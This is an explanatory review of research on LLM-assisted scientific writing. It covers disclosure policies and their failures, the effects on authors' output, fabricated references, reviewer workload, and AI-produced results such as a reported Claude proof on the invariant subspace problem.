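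The main obstacle is that the researchers didn't know when each journal had introduced its policy. They sorted papers going back to 2021 by the rules in force in January 2025, so a journal that adopted a policy in December 2024 counts as having had one since 2021. Publication also takes months, so many papers from early 2025 were probably written under older rules.

The statistical test is also weak. On a logarithmic scale, average monthly growth was 0.042 in journals with a policy and 0.059 in those without. Over 30 months, those rates would increase the share of AI text 3.5-fold in journals with a policy and almost sixfold in the others. This large difference isn't reliable evidence that policies work, because an average of logarithmic changes depends only on the first and last months, and the first month's estimate is small and consists largely of false positives. The test could also easily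 miss a real effect in data this noisy.

Most of the policies don't try to reduce AI writing. According to He and Bu, 96.8% of them permit AI for writing and editing. Even if every author obeyed such a policy, the share of AI text could still rise just as fast, and the policy's success would show up in the number of disclosures instead.

The study found only 76 papers that disclosed using AI for help with the writing, which limits what it can show about disclosure. The researchers searched full texts for AI terms and used an LLM to decide whether each passage described such help. About two thirds of the 76 appeared in journals with an AI policy, and about 70% of all the journals had one, so journals with policies don't seem to have had more than their share of disclosures. The comparison is rough because some journals publish far more papers than others.

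The share of papers disclosing LLM use rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025. Bradford's news article on the published version, *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, gives the starting rate as about 0.1%, which would make the increase fourfold instead of fortyfold. He and Bu suggest that policies may be gradually persuading authors to declare their use. Their full-text sample includes only 4,513 papers from 2025, so the 0.43% represents at most 19 papers. The sample also leans towards open-access journals, whose papers are easier to download.

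He and Bu calculate that in early 2025, about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one with a disclosure. If their estimate is a share of sentences, as in the Stanford study, the number of papers with undisclosed AI text is probably higher.

A better test would compare the share of papers with a declaration in each journal before and after it introduced a policy, using journals without a policy over the same months as a control. The nearly 800 journals that added a disclosure rule between January and October 2025 would be a good first sample. If the share rose in those journals and stayed flat in the control journals, the rule would be the likely cause.

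### Use where ChatGPT is blocked

Bao and colleagues asked whether scientists used ChatGPT less in countries where access to it was restricted. Such restrictions might be expected to work better than requiring disclosure. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in several countries, including China, Russia and Iran, and early users needed a phone number and an internet address from a permitted country to open an account. China also imposed its own restrictions.

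Researchers had ChatGPT polish abstracts written before its release, then trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals. They ran it on about 340,000 preprints posted to arXiv, bioRxiv and medRxiv up to March 2024. By August 2023 the classifier was flagging 22% of abstracts from China, compared with 11% from countries where ChatGPT was legal. Chinese scientists had no major legal alternative until the end of that month, when Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the public.

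Adjusted for field and month, LLM use was 7.9 percentage points higher in blocked countries for biology and medicine papers and 2.2 points higher for arXiv papers. In the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, when it was the only widely available chatbot, the difference was not statistically significant for either group.

These results show that the block failed to keep ChatGPT out of scientific writing. People in blocked countries could buy accounts, phone numbers and access through intermediaries. It is harder to tell whether the block reduced use at all, because scientists in China may have had more reason than most to want help with English, and might have used ChatGPT even more without the block.

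Bao and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing only Asian countries where English isn't an official language, and use was again 2.2 points higher in the blocked countries. But demand can vary widely even among these countries. In the biomedical estimates for 2025, when Chinese authors had plenty of legal models, the LLM-assisted share was 82% in China and 55% in Japan. More than 80% of the preprints from blocked countries came from China, so the comparison is largely between China and other Asian countries.

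### Why authors stay silent

Liang and colleagues suggest that disclosure policies may still be unclear, and the rules give this some support. Some publishers don't require authors to disclose "light editing", a term without clear boundaries, as Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville complains in Bradford's article. An author who asks ChatGPT to improve a paragraph may sincerely consider that light editing, but the Stanford method may still count the result as LLM-modified text. Some undisclosed use is therefore within the rules, so the gap between estimated use and disclosure overstates how many authors break them.

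Most declarations of LLM use come from authors who only polished their English. Nearly all those in astronomy mention grammar, clarity or language editing, as do 68% of the AI disclosures to JAMA Network journals. Confusion over whether editing must be declared therefore doesn't seem to fully explain why authors leave out disclosures. Either many authors declare editing as a precaution, or those who used an LLM more heavily are not declaring it.

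Peter Coles, the journal editor who blogs as telescoper, suspects from experience that authors who declare LLM use understate how much they used it. This is one editor's impression, but it fits a common fear that readers will think less of a paper if they know an LLM helped write it.

The fear has some basis. He and Bu cite research which found that disclosing AI use erodes trust, and that people judge others more harshly for using AI. Neither finding is specific to scientific papers. However, some peer reviewers at ICLR told interviewers that AI-sounding prose made them trust a paper less. Authors who use LLMs can avoid the added risk of disclosure by saying nothing, and they are unlikely to be caught.

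Saad and Ting conclude that authors who don't disclose LLM use are mostly avoiding a stigma, not hiding misconduct, because the uses that others declare are ones journals already allow. But inferring undisclosed uses from declared ones weakens the argument, because people with something to hide are the least likely to declare it. Saad and Ting recommend removing the stigma instead of trying to catch offenders, since the traces that LLMs leave in vocabulary are fading anyway.

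The researchers He and Bu describe authors' reluctance to disclose LLM use as a "cautious approach", but Glynn told Bradford, "I would describe it as a lie", and compared it to concealing a conflict of interest. Glynn wants publishers to drop vague exemptions and to retract papers promptly when AI misuse is obvious.

None of this evidence comes from asking authors why they did not disclose LLM use. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026), a mathematician at Ghent University, describes checking every new arXiv submission in two branches of mathematics during one week of September 2026 for an AI statement. De Bie then planned to write politely to some of the authors about their responsibility to report their methods properly.

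## What does LLM writing do to the quality and volume of science?

Two large studies found that researchers produced between a third and three quarters more papers after they began writing with LLMs, though the way both studies identified LLM users probably exaggerates the increase. References to papers that don't exist have multiplied since 2024, but most LLM-assisted papers seem to contain none. The Stanford study measured only the amount of LLM-written text, so the evidence on its effects comes from later research.

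### Output before and after

In a December 2025 paper in *Science*, Kusumegi and colleagues analyzed 1.2 million preprints from arXiv, 221,000 from bioRxiv and 676,000 from SSRN, an archive for the social sciences, law and the humanities, all posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They left out arXiv's main AI categories so that the boom in AI research wouldn't look like an effect of LLM writing.

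The team applied the Stanford method to each abstract separately to find LLM users. They took the human word rates from abstracts posted in 2022, and the LLM word rates from GPT-3.5's rewrites of the same abstracts. If the method attributed more than 10% of a later abstract to an LLM, they counted the paper as LLM-assisted and its authors as "adopters" from that month on. They then compared changes in adopters' monthly output with the output of authors who never had a flagged abstract. Everyone in the comparison had posted at least four preprints between 2018 and 2021.

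| Archive | Increase in adopters' output | Extra papers per year (second model) | Average papers per author, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, without AI | 36.2% | 0.83 | 2.38 |
| bioRxiv | 52.9% | 0.66 | 1.65 |
| SSRN | 59.8% | 0.55 | 1.83 |

The second model, from the paper's supplement, estimates the increase as a number of papers instead of a percentage. Dividing the extra papers by the 2022 average gives 35% for arXiv, 40% for bioRxiv and 30% for SSRN. This method halves the SSRN estimate, so the exact percentages depend a good deal on the model.

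The gains were largest for authors who probably had the most trouble with English. Among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, output rose by 89% on both bioRxiv and SSRN. Among authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, it rose by 40% on bioRxiv and 46% on SSRN. The difference was smaller on arXiv, where output rose by 38% for the first group and 24% for the second. (The main article gives 43% instead of 38%, but the supplement gives 43% for authors with East Asian names anywhere in the world.) Less experienced authors also gained more than experienced ones, though the difference was clear only on arXiv.

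### Productive authors are easier to flag

Liang and colleagues designed their method for large collections, but Kusumegi and colleagues used it to classify single abstracts. A commentary on their article, *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2026), defends this by arguing that statistical comparisons can tolerate some misclassified papers.

That is true if the errors have nothing to do with how much an author publishes, but here they do. One flagged abstract is enough to count an author as an adopter, so someone who posts many papers has more chances of being flagged by mistake. Someone who stopped posting after 2022 can't be flagged at all.

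A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose LLMs had no effect on anyone's output and the method wrongly flagged 5% of human-written abstracts. Of 1,000 authors who were equally productive before 2023, half then post two papers each and half post eight, for unrelated reasons. The method would flag 10% of the authors with two papers and 34% of those with eight. The supposed adopters would average 6.7 papers and everyone else 4.5, an apparent gain of 46%.

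The 5% figure is made up, and real authors' output may vary less than this. The actual analysis also leaves out the month of adoption, which excludes the flagged paper but does not remove the bias. The same bias arises among genuine LLM users, because those who post more papers are more likely to be flagged.

Other errors make the estimates too low. Authors who edit an LLM's text heavily may not be flagged, so some LLM users end up in the comparison group. Co-authors who wrote none of a flagged paper still count as adopters, which adds noise. In fields where papers most often have a single author, the estimated increase was 25%.

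Kusumegi and colleagues ran many checks, but these don't settle how large the bias is. Raising the cut-off from 10% to 50% lowered the estimates to 20% for arXiv, 16% for bioRxiv and 43% for SSRN. They think this happened because lighter LLM users moved into the comparison group, but fewer false alarms would also lower the estimates. When they excluded authors whose status was unclear, the estimates rose to between 38% and 72%. In that test, though, authors qualified for the comparison group only if all their abstracts scored below 10%, which is easier for people who post few papers.

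Output also rose among adopters whose flagged abstract had been confirmed by GPTZero, a commercial detector, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the whole increase. The larger gains among authors in Asia also suggest a real effect, because there is no obvious reason chance errors would produce that pattern. A placebo test could measure the bias directly by applying the same procedure to papers from before ChatGPT, with an invented release date, since any gain it found would be false.

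### Peer-reviewed papers

Researchers can post more preprints without any of them passing peer review, so *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch, 2025) looked at journal articles in economics, psychology and other social sciences. The study classified authors as LLM users if 12 words associated with LLM writing made up a larger share of their titles and abstracts in 2023–2025 than in 2019–2022. It matched 53,709 of these authors with the same number of other authors who had similar publication records before ChatGPT.

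The LLM users published 19% more than the matched authors in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025. Alternative versions of the analysis gave 2025 figures between 52% and 88%. In absolute terms, the increase is about half a paper per year, because the matched authors had averaged only 0.64 papers in 2022.

The extra papers appeared in prestigious journals as well as weak ones. Output in the top 5% of journals rose by 81%, compared with 71% elsewhere. The average prestige of the journals rose by about 1%. Each author's best journal of the year was 5% more prestigious and the worst was 3% less, as one would expect from people who simply publish more. When Filimonovic and colleagues held the number of papers constant, the gain for the best journal shrank to 2.8% but remained statistically significant, and the loss for the worst journal was no longer significant.

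Productive authors are probably easier to identify as LLM users in this study too. If one abstract in ten contains a marker word by chance, an author with one paper after 2022 has a 10% chance of using one, and an author with five papers 41%. Matching authors on their output before 2023 can't correct for this. The design does improve on the preprint study by including only authors who published at least once after ChatGPT's release.

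Early-career researchers and authors in countries whose languages are very different from English gained the most. Two studies using different papers and marker words have now found the largest increase where writing in English is hardest. This is the best evidence so far that LLMs lower a language barrier, although neither study measured the time authors saved. Some of the extra output may also come from authors using LLMs for coding or data analysis, which word counts in abstracts can't detect.

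More output and more readers don't necessarily mean better papers. Filimonovic and colleagues cite Bao and colleagues, whose study of countries that block ChatGPT found that ChatGPT-assisted preprints attracted more views and downloads, but not more citations or better journal placement.

### Does good prose still indicate good research?

Before LLMs, papers written in more complex English were somewhat more likely to be published. Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether this still held for preprints posted since 2023. They measured complexity with the Flesch formula, which combines sentence length and syllables per word, and recorded whether each preprint had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

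LLM-assisted abstracts were more complex on average. Among papers without signs of LLM use, those with more complex abstracts were still more likely to be published, but among LLM-assisted papers, they were less likely to be. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR. It also appeared when the team counted promotional words instead of measuring complexity.

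The reversal is consistent but small. LLM-assisted preprints tend to be newer, so they had less time to be published before June 2024. After the team adjusted for month and field, a 20-point increase in complexity raised the odds of publication by about 4% for other arXiv papers and lowered them by about 4% for LLM-assisted ones. Without the adjustment, the increase was 8% and the decrease was 16%.

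Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex LLM prose often hides weak research. Long words may instead indicate how much of an abstract the LLM wrote. The reversal came mainly from word length and was much weaker for sentence length, and the method that sorted the papers also relies on vocabulary. Authors who leave more of the writing to an LLM may also differ in ways that affect their chances with reviewers, such as their English or experience.

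Either way, editors can learn less than before from a well-written abstract. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely more on authors' reputations and universities. That would hurt the researchers who gain most from help with English.

### References to papers that don't exist

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for invented references among 111 million citations in 2.5 million papers, most of them from 2020 to 2025. They found 95.1% of the cited titles in two large databases. They then removed references to non-academic sources such as news articles, corrected badly extracted titles and searched for the rest on Google Scholar.

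Some real papers still couldn't be found because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the team counted only the increase in unmatched references over the rate before LLMs. Like a frequency gap for marker words, this increase gives an estimated total but doesn't show which references are invented.

| Archive | Estimated share of references that are invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
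|---|---|---|
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |

The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932 invented references in the four archives. Subtracting the earlier rate matters because automated reference checks raise many false alarms. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects its own first version, which reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers couldn't be traced. Software that extracts references from PDFs can break a genuine identifier or mistake part of a table for a citation.

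But subtraction removes only errors that stay constant. If the databases cover the newest papers less well, some genuine references to recent work would count as invented.

The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about a year after LLM text started to spread in abstracts. Zhao and colleagues suggest the delay reflects the arrival of AI search and research assistants that supply citations. If so, many authors were using LLMs to improve their prose well before they started using them to get references.

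Invented references were more common in arXiv subfields with more LLM text, but the correlation was 0.44, so LLM use accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between subfields. Most of the increase in unmatched references came from papers with a few of them among many good ones. Very few papers had mostly unmatched references.

Before 2023, senior authors of papers with unmatched references tended to publish less than senior authors of similar papers, by 62% on arXiv and 27% in PubMed Central. By 2025, they were publishing about as much. Some of the growth in output therefore comes from authors who don't check what an LLM gives them, though these figures can't show how much.

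### A stricter count in medicine

In May 2026, a team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University published a separate audit in *The Lancet*, covering nearly 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that the team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The twelvefold rise in many headlines is the increase in fabricated references per 10,000 papers, from 4 to 51 by the end of 2025.

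That is still only about 0.013% of the references the team checked, roughly a twentieth of the 0.27% Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central. Much of the difference probably comes from which references each team could check. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), Topaz's team checked only references with a PubMed identifier, a number PubMed assigns to each article in its index, and excluded the other 23%. An invented article has no identifier, so the audit could find it only if the reference carried the number of a different article. Most invented references may be in the excluded 23%.

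About 91% of the references the audit labelled as fabricated were in fact fake. But the team didn't measure how many fake references the audit missed (*Practical Neurology*), so the *Lancet* figures are best read as a minimum. Zhao's estimate is probably closer to the true total, but its exact size is less certain.

Neither audit can prove that an LLM invented a given reference. Some patterns in the *Lancet* data look like the work of paper mills, businesses that sell fake or poor-quality manuscripts. For example, the same two authors were at the centre of 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025, which together contained 15 fabricated references.

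Invented references usually survive the checks that papers go through. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of those in arXiv submissions get past its moderators. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references that were later published in journals, and 85% of those references were still in the published version. When Topaz's team did its audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the researchers works. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated, and other articles, including systematic reviews that doctors rely on, have already cited some of them.

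### Which real papers get cited

Kusumegi and colleagues found signs that LLMs lead scientists to cite a wider range of work, rather than narrowing science by sending everyone to the same famous papers. After adopting LLMs, authors cited 12% more books, and the papers they cited were about four months newer and slightly less cited. The shift to newer papers is the most reliable result. The differences in books and citation counts mostly disappeared when the team compared papers by the same first or last author.

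Data on readers show a similar pattern. After Microsoft added an LLM to its search engine Bing in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened 26% more books and somewhat newer papers than those who came from Google.

Zhao and colleagues, however, found a bias towards well-known researchers. Real scientists named in invented references had on average 69% more publications than those named in comparable genuine references. The genuine references in the same papers also favoured prominent authors. These results don't necessarily conflict, because authors who let invented references through may rely on an LLM's suggestions far more than the average LLM user. The Stanford team found that LLM-heavy abstracts resemble one another more closely, but that finding is about the text of papers, not their citations.

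### The load on reviewers

Every extra submission, good or bad, takes up a reviewer's time. The machine learning conference ICML received more than 24,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, over twice as many as for 2025, according to Nature's *How AI slop is causing a crisis in computer science*. ICLR's 2024 papers received about four reviews each, and at that rate ICML would need more than 90,000. arXiv submissions have risen by over 50%, and its moderators now reject more than 2,400 a month, five times as many as before.

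Nature links the boom partly to LLMs raising researchers' output "by as much as 89.3%". That figure is for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions who post biology preprints, so it is a poor guide to machine learning. When Kusumegi and colleagues added AI papers to their arXiv sample, the estimated gain was 48%. Even if every author submitted 48% more papers, submissions wouldn't double, so many of the extra ones must come from new authors or from the growth of AI research.

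The larger worry is how easy it has become to produce a paper that looks real. Raphael Wimmer, who studies human–computer interaction at the University of Regensburg, took 54 seconds to write up a nonexistent experiment with OpenAI's writing tool Prism. A reviewer might spend hours on such a paper before noticing anything wrong. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that journals could use AI to check methods and claims, but they don't know whether this would help reviewers or create new problems.

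### One share, three kinds of paper

The share of LLM-written text in scientific papers is a poor measure of their quality because it combines very different kinds of papers. These include sound studies whose authors asked ChatGPT to fix the English, careless or fraudulent papers, and good research that an AI did and wrote up itself.

Polished prose is probably by far the most common effect. Holzwarth and colleagues, in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimate that 89% of biomedical papers from December 2025 were LLM-assisted. The *Lancet* audit found a fabricated reference in one of every 277 papers from a few weeks later. Even if all of those papers were LLM-assisted, they would make up only about one in 250 LLM-assisted papers. The true proportion of careless papers is higher, because the audit misses many invented references and a paper can be careless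 in other ways. But editors can't use signs of an LLM to find the bad papers when nearly nine papers in ten show them.

Research by AI is the clearest evidence that machine-written text can be good science. On 2 December 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, as Antipov (2026) reported in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which extend the lengths and angles of ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. A bounded linear operator is a rule that moves the points of such a space without stretching any of them beyond a fixed factor. For decades, mathematicians had asked whether every such operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (the standard kind) maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the subspace containing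 only zero. Claude's paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator that maps no such subspace into itself.

Anthropic's researchers read the paper, confirmed the argument and improved the presentation. Anthropic also released a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent rebuild that passed three separate checking programs. The audit also confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem rather than the version for a broader class of spaces, where mathematicians already had counterexamples.

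Another case is a paper by Claude on the Riemann zeta function, also with a formal proof, which Anthropic published in August 2026. In November, Anthropic announced two results in theoretical physics in *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026).

A perfect measure of LLM text would give Claude's proof and Wimmer's imaginary experiment the same score, close to 100%. If a mathematician wrote up an AI's proof by hand, the score would be zero. Readers can check a proof from the text alone, whoever wrote it. To find out whether an experiment took place, they need the data, the code or another laboratory that can repeat it.
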